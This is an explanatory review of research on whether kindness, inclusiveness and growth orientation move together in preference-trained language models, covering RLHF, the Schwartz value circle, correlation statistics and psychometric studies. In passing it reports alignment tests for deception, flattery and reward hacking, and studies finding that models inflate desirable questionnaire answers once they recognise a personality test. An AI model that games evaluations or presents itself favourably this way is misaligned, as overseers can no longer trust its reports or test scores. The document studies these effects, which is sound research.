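# Do values in preference-trained language models move together, and is training the cause?

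## What does it mean for a model's values to move together?

Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers tune these models on judgements about which of two answers is better, and the tuned models often seem kind, inclusive and supportive of people learning and improving. Researchers want to know whether these traits move together, meaning that a model with more of one has more of the others, and whether the tuning causes this.

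An answer can be warm, inclusive or growth-oriented without being all three. Suppose a user who runs an amateur choir complains that a newcomer who can't read music is slowing down rehearsals, and asks what to do. One answer might thank the organiser for years of unpaid work, call the exhaustion natural, and advise asking the newcomer to leave and returning to songs the choir already knows. Another might say bluntly that the rehearsals are badly planned, then explain how to send out recordings in advance, seat the newcomer beside a strong singer, and learn to teach by ear. The first answer is warm but neither inclusive nor growth-oriented, while the second is inclusive and growth-oriented but not warm. If each trait is either high or low, there are eight possible combinations, and a competent writer could produce any of them, so if models produce only one or two, that pattern needs an explanation.

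The warm answer is also kind to the organiser but hardly to the newcomer. Psychologists who study human values distinguish concern for the person in the conversation from concern for people outside it.

### Attributing a value to a model

In this literature, a model's values are patterns in its answers. *Values in the Wild*, a study by Huang, Durmus and colleagues from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, defines a value as a normative consideration that guides how a model reasons about or settles on a response, and makes no claim about the model's intrinsic properties. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read conversations and name the values that the assistant's side of each one favoured. For example, if a user complains that a job does not match the role they signed up for and the assistant suggests reshaping the role, the label is "personal agency"; if it suggests using the mismatch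 to build new skills, the label is "professional growth". The method yielded 3,307 distinct labels from 308,210 conversations on subjective matters, all from one week of February 2025, and human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time.

*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to apply psychological tests to models, similarly uses "construct" to mean a systematic response pattern that the tests can measure, without assuming that any experience or genuine psychological state lies behind it. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) also treats AI values as behavioural traits that a model can express in text. It uses everyday labels such as clarity and honesty rather than the categories of human surveys, which ask people how much they agree with statements about, for example, enjoying luxury.

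A label is useful for measurement only if an answer can fail to qualify for it. The prompt for writing value definitions in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) requires each definition to name one observable disposition whose opposite is a coherent way of behaving, not merely "being bad". The three traits meet this requirement because an assistant can be blunt instead of kind, cater to insiders instead of including more people, and recommend staying put instead of recommending practice. The prompt also forbids balancing phrases such as "while still being compassionate". This matters for studying correlations because a definition of growth that already includes compassion will correlate with kindness whatever the model does.

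One argument can also produce several value labels. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gives the example of a friend who eats the user's food and borrows things without asking. From one short argument for confronting the friend, GPT-4o extracted respect for personal space, personal autonomy, respect for boundaries and respect for property. Those four labels will often appear together, partly because they are overlapping descriptions of the same argument.

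### From web text to preference training

A model learns its behavior in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict what comes next in a large body of text from websites, books and articles. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of writing, cruel or kind, but has not been trained as an assistant.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that SFT is limited because politeness, tone and harmlessness rarely have one correct answer that somebody could write down. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the developer then has the model write two answers to the same prompt and asks a person or another AI model which is better.

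Many such comparisons go into training a reward model, often a language model whose final output layer the developer has replaced with one that gives a single number. The usual assumption about how the numbers relate to the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Write R(x, A) for the reward of answer A to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,A)}}{e^{R(x,A)} + e^{R(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,A) - R(x,B))}}$$

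If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward changes no prediction. As Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons can therefore reveal only relative rewards.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model to write answers with higher reward, with a penalty for moving far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

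A judge never has to say why an answer won at any point in this sequence. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of comparisons, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change, and advised checking the latest sources. The replies differ in accuracy, length and caution, and a vote for either does not show which of the three mattered. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory textbook, traces the method partly to economics, where a classic theorem shows that a single utility number can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey certain axioms. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of the accompanying course, essentially none of the conditions holds in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing,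 and have many dimensions that the method reduces to one number. A vote between the two choir answers would likewise reward or punish three traits at once.

### Four senses of "together"

A correlation measures how closely two scores rise and fall together. To calculate it, we express each score as the number of standard deviations it lies above or below its average, multiply the two numbers for each case, and average the products. The result, r, ranges from −1 (one score rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. The meaning of r depends on what the cases are.

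If each case is a whole model, r measures correlation across models, or whether models that score high on kindness also tend to score high on inclusiveness. The sample is only as large as the number of models tested, and models that share a developer or a base model are not independent cases.

If each case is one answer, or one persona that the model plays, r describes correlation across answers within a single model. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of correlation in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* They gave six models a 57-item values questionnaire, 300 times for each kind of prompt, and checked whether the answers were related to one another as human answers are. With plain instructions, they were not. When the prompt told the model to answer as a person who cares about one named value, its answers about the other values followed much the same pattern as people's.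 A correlation across answers therefore depends partly on what makes the answers differ.

Values can also move together under training. If a researcher trains a model to be kinder and its inclusiveness changes too, that change is transfer. Unlike a correlation, transfer has a direction, so training kindness might raise inclusiveness even if training inclusiveness has no effect on kindness.

The remaining sense concerns the network's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the list that summarises a prompt and its answer has 4,096 entries. A trait may correspond to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of the entries that grows when the trait is present. If the directions for kindness and inclusiveness nearly coincide, adding either one to the activations will strengthen both traits.

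Each of these can hold without the others. Suppose two models are scored on a ten-point scale. Model A gets 9 for kindness and 6 for growth orientation on condolence letters, and 7 and 8 on study plans. Model B gets 5 and 2 on the letters, and 3 and 4 on the plans. Model A averages 8 for kindness and 7 for growth orientation, and model B averages 4 and 3, so the kinder model is also the more growth-oriented one. Within each model, however, the kinder answer is the less growth-oriented one, which is the opposite of what the averages suggest.

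Strong transfer between values can also fail to produce a correlation across models. If every developer trained kindness to the same level, the models would hardly differ in it, leaving almost no variation to correlate with other values. Two traits with separate internal directions can still rise together because the training data rewarded both. And a shared direction can go undetected in a test whose prompts never push the model along it. Correlations across finished models are therefore weak evidence on their own that *training* makes values move together, since they do not show what would have happened to one value if a developer had changed only the other.

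### One number for many traits

With more than two traits, researchers often summarise the whole table of correlations by its first principal component: the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, where the squares of the weights add up to 1. Suppose that k traits, each with variance 1, all correlate with one another at the same r, and that r is not negative. The best weights are then equal. The equally weighted sum has variance 1 + (k−1)r, the total variance is k, and the share that the first component captures is

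$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

For three traits, this gives 33% at r = 0 and 73% at r = 0.6. Finding 33% of the variance is therefore no sign of common structure, because three unrelated traits would produce the same figure. The baseline falls as the number of traits grows. Ten traits give 10% at r = 0 and 64% at r = 0.6, so the same correlation produces a smaller share in a longer list.

A high share suggests that the traits have some common structure, but not what kind. For a general factor, meaning a single dimension of overall "goodness" along which all the traits rise and fall together, the traits' weights must also have the same sign. In people, the weights for different values do not all have the same sign.

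### The Schwartz circle

The usual framework for human values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* describes ten values that people in all cultures recognise, each standing for a motivational goal. Pursuing one goal helps with some of the others and gets in the way of the rest, so the values form a circle with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. On one axis, benevolence and universalism, which concern the welfare of others, oppose power and achievement, which concern one's own interests. On the other, self-direction and stimulation, which favour independence and new experience, oppose security, conformity and tradition. Schwartz reports that samples from 67 nations support this structure, even though individuals differ widely in which values they put first.

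Kindness maps roughly onto benevolence, which is concern for the welfare of people one is in frequent contact with. Inclusiveness maps roughly onto universalism, which is understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature. The two values are adjacent, but they can diverge, as in the choir organiser's case.

Growth orientation has no settled place on Schwartz's circle of values. If it means exploring, creating and choosing for oneself, it belongs with self-direction, which is next to universalism. If it means getting better in order to succeed, it belongs with achievement, which Schwartz defines as personal success through demonstrating competence by social standards. Achievement is opposite benevolence because pursuing one's own success tends to get in the way of helping others who need it. Schwartz (2022) observes that meeting social standards may calm anxiety and may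 also affirm a person's sense of competence. Affirming competence is close to what many people mean by growth.

A general factor and the circle therefore predict different patterns for the same three traits:

| Pair of traits | General factor | Circle, growth as self-direction | Circle, growth as achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness and inclusiveness | positive | positive | positive |
| Inclusiveness and growth | positive | positive | negative |
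| Kindness and growth | positive | weaker than inclusiveness and growth | negative |

The size of the first component doesn't show whether all the values rise together or some rise as others fall. If kindness and inclusiveness correlate at 0.6, and growth, read as achievement, correlates with each at −0.4, the first component still captures about 65% of the variance. That is nearly as much as the 73% in the case where all three rise together, but growth has the opposite sign from the other two. Psychologists usually subtract each respondent's average over all values before comparing scores, and this centring also affects which of the two patterns appears.

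Schwartz's circle of human values may not carry over to an assistant. In the circle, achievement conflicts with benevolence because a person who works for their own success has less to give to others. But an assistant that urges a user to practise is promoting the user's success, which is arguably a form of benevolence. Huang and colleagues found equivalents for all of Schwartz's values in Claude's answers. Their taxonomy files "personal growth" under personal values, beside artistic expression and pleasure, but we can't tell from that label whose growth is meant. A positive correlation between kindness and growth in a model might therefore mean that its values are structured differently from human values, or only that someone else benefits from the growth.

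### Rival causes

If kindness, inclusiveness and growth orientation rise together in tuned models, five explanations are possible, and several could be true at once.

A base model may learn kindness, inclusiveness and encouragement together from web text, if people who write kindly also tend to write inclusively and encouragingly. The correlation may also come from preference data, if judges keep choosing answers that show all three traits and the reward model cannot separate the trait that led to the choice from the others. The model may have generalised a persona, so that training on some traits of a helpful assistant also produces the character's other traits, including ones that no comparison rewarded. Developers may have designed the combination deliberately, through methods such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model against written principles, or character training, which aims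 at chosen traits. Or the correlation may come from measurement, if a model agrees with every questionnaire item that sounds good, or a rater who likes an answer scores it higher on every scale.

Rozen and colleagues found human-like value correlations in models under one kind of prompt. They leave open whether the models acquired these correlations in pre-training or in later tuning, and propose testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in its training. Ye and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, noting that researchers still disagree about whether tests built for people capture stable patterns in models at all, or only sophisticated statistical mimicry.

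## Do values correlate across models and across answers?

No published study appears to have scored kindness, inclusiveness and growth orientation together across a range of models. Some researchers have correlated scores on broader tests of good behaviour, such as honesty and resistance to flattery. Others have measured Schwartz's values, which include near equivalents of the three traits.

### Alignment tests across OpenAI's models

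In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI scored 13 of the company's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 alignment evaluations. These test whether a model behaves as people would want, and cover deception, flattery, factual accuracy, health advice and reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in a task instead of doing it). The researchers arranged every score so that higher meant better behaviour, then calculated Spearman's ρ for each pair of evaluations. This is the ordinary correlation applied to rankings, so it equals 1 when two evaluations rank the models in the same order.

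The average correlation over all 528 pairs of tests was 0.107. To see what chance alone would produce, the researchers shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times, which breaks any real link between tests, and recalculated the average each time. In 95% of the shuffles, it fell between −0.019 and 0.029. The real average is well above that range, so the tests are related, but only weakly. At a correlation of 0.107, the ranking on one test accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the ranking on another.

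The first principal component captured 28.2% of the variance, against 15.3% to 20.8% in the shuffled data. With 33 unrelated tests and a very large number of models, each component would capture only about 3%. The shuffled figures are higher because 13 models allow at most 12 components, and the largest of them captures chance correlations in the small sample.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also estimated the first component from 32 tests and used it to predict how the models would rank on the remaining test. Predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.288 on average, compared with −0.098 to 0.097 for shuffled data. This is better evidence of common structure than the share of variance, because the prediction could have failed.

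Two tests of whether a model recognises that it can't answer a question rank the models similarly, but EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, which both measure reward hacking, do not. If two tests of the same behaviour rank models differently, the average correlation of 0.107 must be low partly because some tests are noisy or narrow. The underlying dispositions could be more closely related than that.

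The researchers built a set of realistic conversations to test seven "beneficial traits". The combined score correlated with the other tests more strongly than most scores did, with an average correlation of 0.25, including 0.84 with a test of deception. The seven traits include fairness, defined as applying standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places, which is fairly close to inclusiveness. They don't include warmth or growth orientation.

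Jagadeesh and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to this set of models. One company's models probably share much of their training data and many of their behavioural guidelines, so scores on two tests can rise together because of a decision that no other developer made. The tests are also an imperfect measure of values. Most are designed to detect failures, so a model can score well by avoiding deception and reward hacking even if it is curt to everyone. A model can also pass some of the tests by refusing to answer.

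### Value profiles across developers

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured Schwartz's ten values in 44 models from several developers. They collected 104 questions from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five answers to each. Then 681 people rated how similar the answers were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each answer. They also filled in one of Schwartz's questionnaires. An answer became a test item for benevolence, for example, if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with people's benevolence scores.

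This procedure avoids relying on what an answer appears to express. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write 80 answers that each expressed a given value, only 9 appealed to the people who held that value. An answer can also appeal to people whose values differ from the one it seems to express. One answer advised a lonely person to get back in touch with family and old friends, which sounds like benevolence, but it appealed to people who scored high on achievement and power.

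The models then rated the same answers on the same six-point scale. Han and colleagues averaged each model's ratings for each value and subtracted the model's average over all items. Most models put benevolence, security and self-direction at the top, and power, achievement and tradition at the bottom. The researchers think instruction tuning and safety training probably explain this, but they tested no untuned models for comparison.

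A profile that all the models share is not yet a correlation. What matters here is whether a model with *more* benevolence than other models also has more universalism or self-direction. Han and colleagues don't report this, but their main table gives scores for 27 models, and calculating the correlations from it gives:

| Pair of values | Correlation across 27 models |
|---|---|
| Benevolence and universalism | 0.84 |
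| Benevolence and self-direction | 0.80 |
| Universalism and self-direction | 0.63 |
| Benevolence and achievement | −0.70 |
| Universalism and achievement | −0.58 |

Kinder models are also more inclusive by this measure. They are more growth-oriented if growth means exploring and choosing for oneself, and less so if it means getting ahead. This is roughly what Schwartz's circle predicts, except that self-direction in these models correlates more closely with benevolence than with universalism, its neighbor on the circle.

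These correlations are much higher than OpenAI's, partly because of the method. Many test items count towards more than one value. Han and colleagues found 154 cases in which an answer appealed to people high in either of two values, and 84% of these involved values close together on the circle. A model that favours such an answer gains on both scores. The scores are also centred, so each model's scores must average out to roughly zero. Some values therefore have to fall when others rise, and the scores could not reveal a general factor even if one existed.

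Uncentred scores can also be misleading. In the same study, Han and colleagues scored the models on five personality traits without subtracting an average. Agreeableness and neuroticism correlated at 0.93 across the 27 models, although psychologists usually find that agreeable people are less neurotic. Some models seem to choose "like me" more often than others, whatever the item describes.

### Capability and model generation as common causes

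Smaller models' scores tend to be close to zero for every value and to vary less from one value to another. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the variance of the ten scores is 0.002 at 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and 0.249 at 14 billion. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the variance rises from 0.011 at 4 billion parameters to 0.079 at 27 billion. But the smallest Qwen2.5 model and the smallest of a family of DeepSeek models have more varied scores than the next size up.

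Differences in how flat models' scores are can create correlations on their own. Suppose every model has the same priorities and differs only in how strongly it expresses them. A weak model scores 0.1 for benevolence, 0.05 for universalism and −0.05 for achievement, while a strong one scores 0.8, 0.4 and −0.4. Across such models, benevolence and universalism would correlate perfectly, and achievement would have a perfect negative correlation with both. Yet the models would differ only in the strength of their scores, which may just be how well each one can tell the answers apart.

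Capability is then a common cause, meaning something that affects both values and makes them correlate even if neither influences the other. The usual way to check for this is a partial correlation. Write r with subscripts x and y for the correlation between two values, and let z be capability. The correlation that remains among models of equal capability is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

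The product in the numerator is the correlation we would expect if capability were the only link between the two values. If kindness and inclusiveness correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.7 with capability, the product is 0.49 and the partial correlation is 0.01 divided by 0.51, or about 0.02. Capability would then account for nearly all of the moderate correlation between the two values.

The result depends on how well we measure capability. If a noisy benchmark lowers each value's correlation with capability from 0.7 to 0.6, the same formula gives 0.22, and we would wrongly conclude that the values are linked independently of capability.

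We can apply the formula to the 27 models by replacing capability with the spread of a model's scores, meaning their typical distance from zero. If we calculate the spread from the seven values outside the pairs in question, the measure is rough and the adjustment probably removes too little. Using all ten values gives a better measure, but it includes the scores we are trying to correlate, so the adjustment probably removes too much.

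| Pair of values | Unadjusted | Adjusted for spread of seven values | Adjusted for spread of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence and universalism | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Benevolence and self-direction | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Universalism and self-direction | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Kindness remains linked to both inclusiveness and self-direction either way. The link between inclusiveness and self-direction is less certain and could mostly reflect how sharply a model expresses its preferences.

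Jagadeesh and colleagues made a similar adjustment with a direct measure of capability. They averaged each model's standardised scores on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering, then removed the part of every alignment score that this average predicted. The mean correlation between tests fell from 0.107 to 0.063, still above the chance range of −0.020 to 0.029. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings on left-out tests fell from 0.288 to 0.165. The first component's share hardly changed, at 28.8%. Capability therefore explains a good part of the weak common structure in OpenAI's models, but apparently not all of it.

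A change in capability, such as added reasoning, might move several values at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can work through a problem before answering. With this "thinking" switched on, its benevolence score rose from 0.65 to 0.95, universalism from 0.32 to 0.47 and self-direction from 0.40 to 0.71, while achievement fell from −0.33 to −0.48. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its thinking version differ in the same directions, but by less. Han and colleagues speculate that step-by-step reasoning reinforces ethical leanings. Reasoning could also make a model better at working out which answer sounds most caring.

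A model's generation is a related common cause that a capability score doesn't fully capture. OpenAI's combined score for beneficial traits rose from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking. A new release usually brings new training data, guidelines and safety work along with better problem-solving. If a company improves its examples of kind answers and its examples of inclusive answers in the same year, the two traits will correlate across its releases even if training one never changes the other.

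Between versions 24.09 and 25.01 of Mistral Small, benevolence rose from −0.22 to 0.92, universalism from 0.08 to 0.40, and self-direction from −0.38 to 0.60, while achievement fell from −0.02 to −0.52. Han and colleagues call this a substantial realignment but don't know its cause. We can't tell whether Mistral changed one thing that affected all four values or several things that each affected one value.

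Adjusting for capability or release date can also remove some of the correlation that training caused. This happens with capability, for example, if preference training makes models kinder and more inclusive, and developers who do more of it also build more capable models. The adjusted correlation measures only what is left among equally capable models, so we can't use it to work out how much of the original correlation came from training.

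### How little a few models can tell us

Even without common causes, a correlation from a handful of models is very uncertain. The standard way to calculate a margin of error converts r to a scale on which the errors are roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here z is the converted correlation, not capability, and n is the number of independent models. For r = 0.5 and n = 10, z is 0.549 and the standard error is 0.378. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval from about −0.19 to 0.86. A correlation of 0.5 across ten models is therefore compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a very strong positive one. The interval for r = 0.5 excludes zero only when there are at least 16 independent models.

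With OpenAI's 13 models, the correlation between a single pair of tests reveals almost nothing about whether values move together. A correlation of 0.107 would have a confidence interval from roughly −0.47 to 0.62. The researchers could detect the shared structure only because they averaged over hundreds of pairs.

Models are rarely independent. The 27 models in the Value Portrait table come from seven developers, with eight from OpenAI, and several are successive versions of the same model. If all 27 were independent, the correlation of 0.84 between benevolence and universalism would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.92. If models from the same developer were so alike that each developer counted only once, the interval would run from about 0.24 to 0.98. The right interval is probably somewhere between these two.

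The same concern applies to OpenAI's shuffling test. Shuffling assumes that any model could equally have received any other model's score. But if GPT-5.2 and its coding version are closely related, they will tend to get similar scores on many tests, which creates patterns that shuffled data lack. The range expected by chance is then likely to be wider than the researchers report, and the evidence for common structure somewhat weaker.

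### Correlations within a single model

Comparing answers from one model avoids these problems, because the developer, size and release date are the same for every answer. But researchers need a way to make the answers vary.

Rozen and colleagues tried five kinds of prompt. One gave the model plain instructions. Three others gave it a title and surname; a random age, gender, occupation and hobby; or a short biography that it had written earlier. The fifth, which they call a "value anchor", named a value to care about in a specific phrase, such as obeying all rules and laws. The researchers took these phrases from a different questionnaire, so the model couldn't succeed just by matching the wording of the test.

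The researchers compared the models' results with answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. After centring the scores, they correlated the 19 values in a refined version of Schwartz's theory and drew a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together. On the human map, the values form a rough circle. They then rotated and shifted each model's map to fit the human one and measured the remaining distances. With value anchors, but not with plain prompts, the models came close to both the human circle and the usual human ranking of values.

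The results probably differ because the variation comes from different sources. The researchers ran the models at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same answers every time. At 0.7 the answers vary, but if a model happens to choose 5 instead of 4 on a question about caring for friends, its answer about tolerance need not change. A value anchor, by contrast, changes many answers at once and in a consistent direction.

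Suppose a model plays three personas, each of which rates kindness, inclusiveness and achievement. The persona anchored on kindness rates them 6, 5 and 2, the one anchored on inclusiveness 5, 6 and 2, and the one anchored on achievement 2, 2 and 6. Across the personas, kindness correlates with inclusiveness at 0.88 and with achievement at −0.97. To produce these correlations, the model only has to predict how a person who prizes each value would rate the others.

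Value anchors test a model's knowledge of people more than its own dispositions. A model could perfectly reproduce the circular structure of human values when playing characters and still give everyone the same encouraging, inclusive and kind answers by default. The models in the study, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.1, are also several generations old. Newer ones may play characters better or vary more under plain prompts.

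Han and colleagues ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o, telling it in turn that it held each of the ten values. When they named benevolence, the model's benevolence score rose by only 0.11, perhaps because it was already high, but universalism rose by 0.24, self-direction by 0.44 and security by 1.08. When they named self-direction, self-direction rose by 0.48 and universalism by 0.06, but benevolence fell by 0.32. A single correlation between kindness and growth would hide the fact that promoting benevolence raised self-direction while promoting self-direction lowered benevolence.

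When the researchers told GPT-4o that it valued achievement, its self-direction score rose by 0.63, more than its achievement score, which rose by 0.19. Universalism fell by 0.67 and benevolence by only 0.07. The two readings of growth may therefore rise together when a model portrays an ambitious person, even though they move in opposite directions across the 27 models.

Both of these studies begin with Schwartz's categories. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, instead tried to derive categories from what models write. They relied on an old idea in personality psychology, that a language will have words for any trait important enough to notice. Their software extracted opinions from a large collection of model-written text, named the values behind each opinion, and merged near-duplicates under the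 more frequent name. A model trained to detect values then scored free-form answers. Its judgments matched those of psychologists about 90% of the time on values that were not in its training data.

Ye and colleagues scored 33 tuned models under each of 21 value-anchoring prompts from Rozen and colleagues, and treated the 693 combinations as separate subjects. A principal component analysis produced five factors, which Ye's team named social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. They report that these five factors fit models' answers better than Schwartz's values do, and better predict which of two models is safer.

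Finding five factors is evidence against a single dimension of overall goodness, although the number depends partly on how many components a researcher keeps. Judging by the factors' names, kindness and inclusiveness would both belong to social responsibility. Growth, at least in the sense of becoming more capable, would belong to self-competence, which again separates it from the other two.

But the 693 subjects differ in both model and prompt, and the prompts deliberately told each model to hold different values. A model asked to prize obedience and the same model asked to prize adventure could easily differ more than two models from rival companies. If so, the five factors mainly describe the characters models can play, and we would need to analyse the 33 models under a neutral prompt to learn whether the same factors distinguish the models themselves.

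## How much of the correlation could come from the way values are measured?

Scores on two values can correlate because some models have more of both values, or because a flaw in the test pushes both scores in the same direction. For example, a model might choose whatever answer sounds good, recognise what a question measures, or refuse to answer, and each of these can affect several scores at once. Some scoring methods instead hide a correlation that exists.

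### Social desirability

People often answer questionnaires as they think they should instead of describing themselves accurately. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland et al., 2024) found the same tendency in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The researchers gave the models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and varied how many questions they put in one prompt.

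GPT-4's agreeableness averaged 3.64 on a five-point scale with one question per prompt and 4.41 with 20. Openness, conscientiousness and extraversion also rose, while neuroticism, which most people consider undesirable, fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift was 1.2 times the standard deviation among people. More questions probably make it easier for the model to recognize a personality test. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify their source with over 90% accuracy. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as showing it five questions.

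Some of this shift could be acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. To check, the researchers reworded every item so that agreeing meant having less of the trait. GPT-4's average shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 human standard deviations, so acquiescence can't explain all of the shift.

These models are several generations old, but the results show how desirability can create a correlation across models. Going from one question to ten moved Llama 2's scores by 0.18 human standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62 and Llama 3's by 0.98. If models had identical traits and differed only in how far their scores moved, the model that scored highest on agreeableness would also score highest on openness and conscientiousness.

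In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tested a remedy on nine newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They invented 50 people with known Big Five scores and had each model answer as each person twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. For each trait, they divided the average shift between the two conditions by the standard deviation of the 50 shifts.

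The models responded to the same 60 statements in two formats. In the ordinary format, they rated how accurately each statement described the person. In the forced-choice format, they indicated which statement in each of 30 pairs fitted better, and by how much. The two statements in a pair measured different traits but sounded equally good or equally bad, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure". To match them, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each statement's desirability. On a sample of 100 adjectives, each of these two models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings.

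With ordinary ratings, the instruction to impress moved every model towards the desirable end of every trait, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. Most models had an average effect above 0.5, which Okada and colleagues consider too large to accept. With forced choice, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. The forced-choice scores recovered the invented people's traits somewhat less well, partly because 30 comparisons provide half as many answers as 60 ratings, but most correlations with the true scores were still at least 0.5.

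Instructing a model to make a good impression shows how far its scores can move, but not how much desirability affects its answers without that instruction.

Forced choice also makes it hard to tell whether good traits rise together. In each of the 30 pairs, the statements either both describe the desirable end of their traits or both describe the undesirable end. If a model became more agreeable, conscientious, extraverted and open, and less neurotic, all by the same amount, both statements in a pair would fit it better or both would fit it worse, so its choices would hardly change. Matching for desirability therefore removes most of any real general factor of good traits along with the fake one. Such a test can show that a model is kinder than it is growth-oriented, but it's poorly suited to showing that one model is both kinder and more growth-oriented than another.

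Another remedy is to keep the ratings and adjust for desirability afterwards. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* asked 22 models how much they would want developers to give them more, or less, of each of 173 traits. It scored each trait for alignment and took its valence, or how pleasant people find the word, from a published dataset. A partial correlation then shows whether a model's preferences still follow alignment among equally pleasant words.

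| Model | Correlation with alignment | After adjusting for valence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.04 | −0.29 |

The adjustment removed between 31% and 77% of the correlation in models outside xAI's Grok family. All six Grok models had negative correlations after it, four of them statistically significant. Much of the apparent preference for good traits may therefore be a preference for nice words.

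But adjusting for how pleasant words sound may remove too much. "Honest" sounds pleasant partly because honesty is good, so a model that valued honesty itself would also appear to favour pleasant words. The alignment scores are debatable too, because obedience raises them while autonomy and self-improvement lower them. A model that valued its own growth would score as less aligned, even if it placed just as much value on helping users grow.

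### Recognisable items

Questionnaire items often make it obvious what they measure. For example, a Big Five item for agreeableness asks whether respondents have "a forgiving nature". In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each item measured a given trait or value, and scored their replies from 0 to 1 with F1, a standard measure of accuracy. The average was between 0.69 and 0.83 on four standard questionnaires. It was only 0.09 on the answers in Value Portrait, a test by Han and colleagues that links answers to values using people's ratings instead of the answers' wording.

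If a model can identify which questionnaire items measure benevolence, it can answer them all alike without being especially benevolent in conversation. Song and colleagues therefore profiled eight open models by calculating how likely each was to write each of the Value Portrait answers to real user questions. Two Schwartz questionnaires gave similar rankings of a model's ten values, with an average correlation of 0.74, but their correlation with the profiles based on these probabilities was only about 0.3.

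Answers about the same value also stopped resembling one another when measured by probability. On a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire, the value an item measured explained 53% of the variation in a model's scores, compared with 23% for shuffled labels. It explained no more of the variation in the probabilities than shuffled labels did. Some of this may be noise, since the probability of a fixed text also depends on its phrasing and length. But people's ratings of the same answers showed some of the expected structure, and the gap between the two kinds of ranking remained after adjusting for length.

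The researchers rewrote 84 questionnaire items to test whether obvious wording causes the consistency. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the Big Five questionnaire, the variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, and it fell in all eight models. On the values questionnaire, it fell only from 53% to 43%, and it fell in five models, which could be chance.

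Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the effect of recognisable wording. Song and colleagues compared four base models with their tuned versions. Tuning raised the variation explained from 42% to 61% with the original value items, but left it at about 45% with the rewritten items. Tuning had less effect on the rewritten items in all four pairs, but four pairs are too few to rule out chance.

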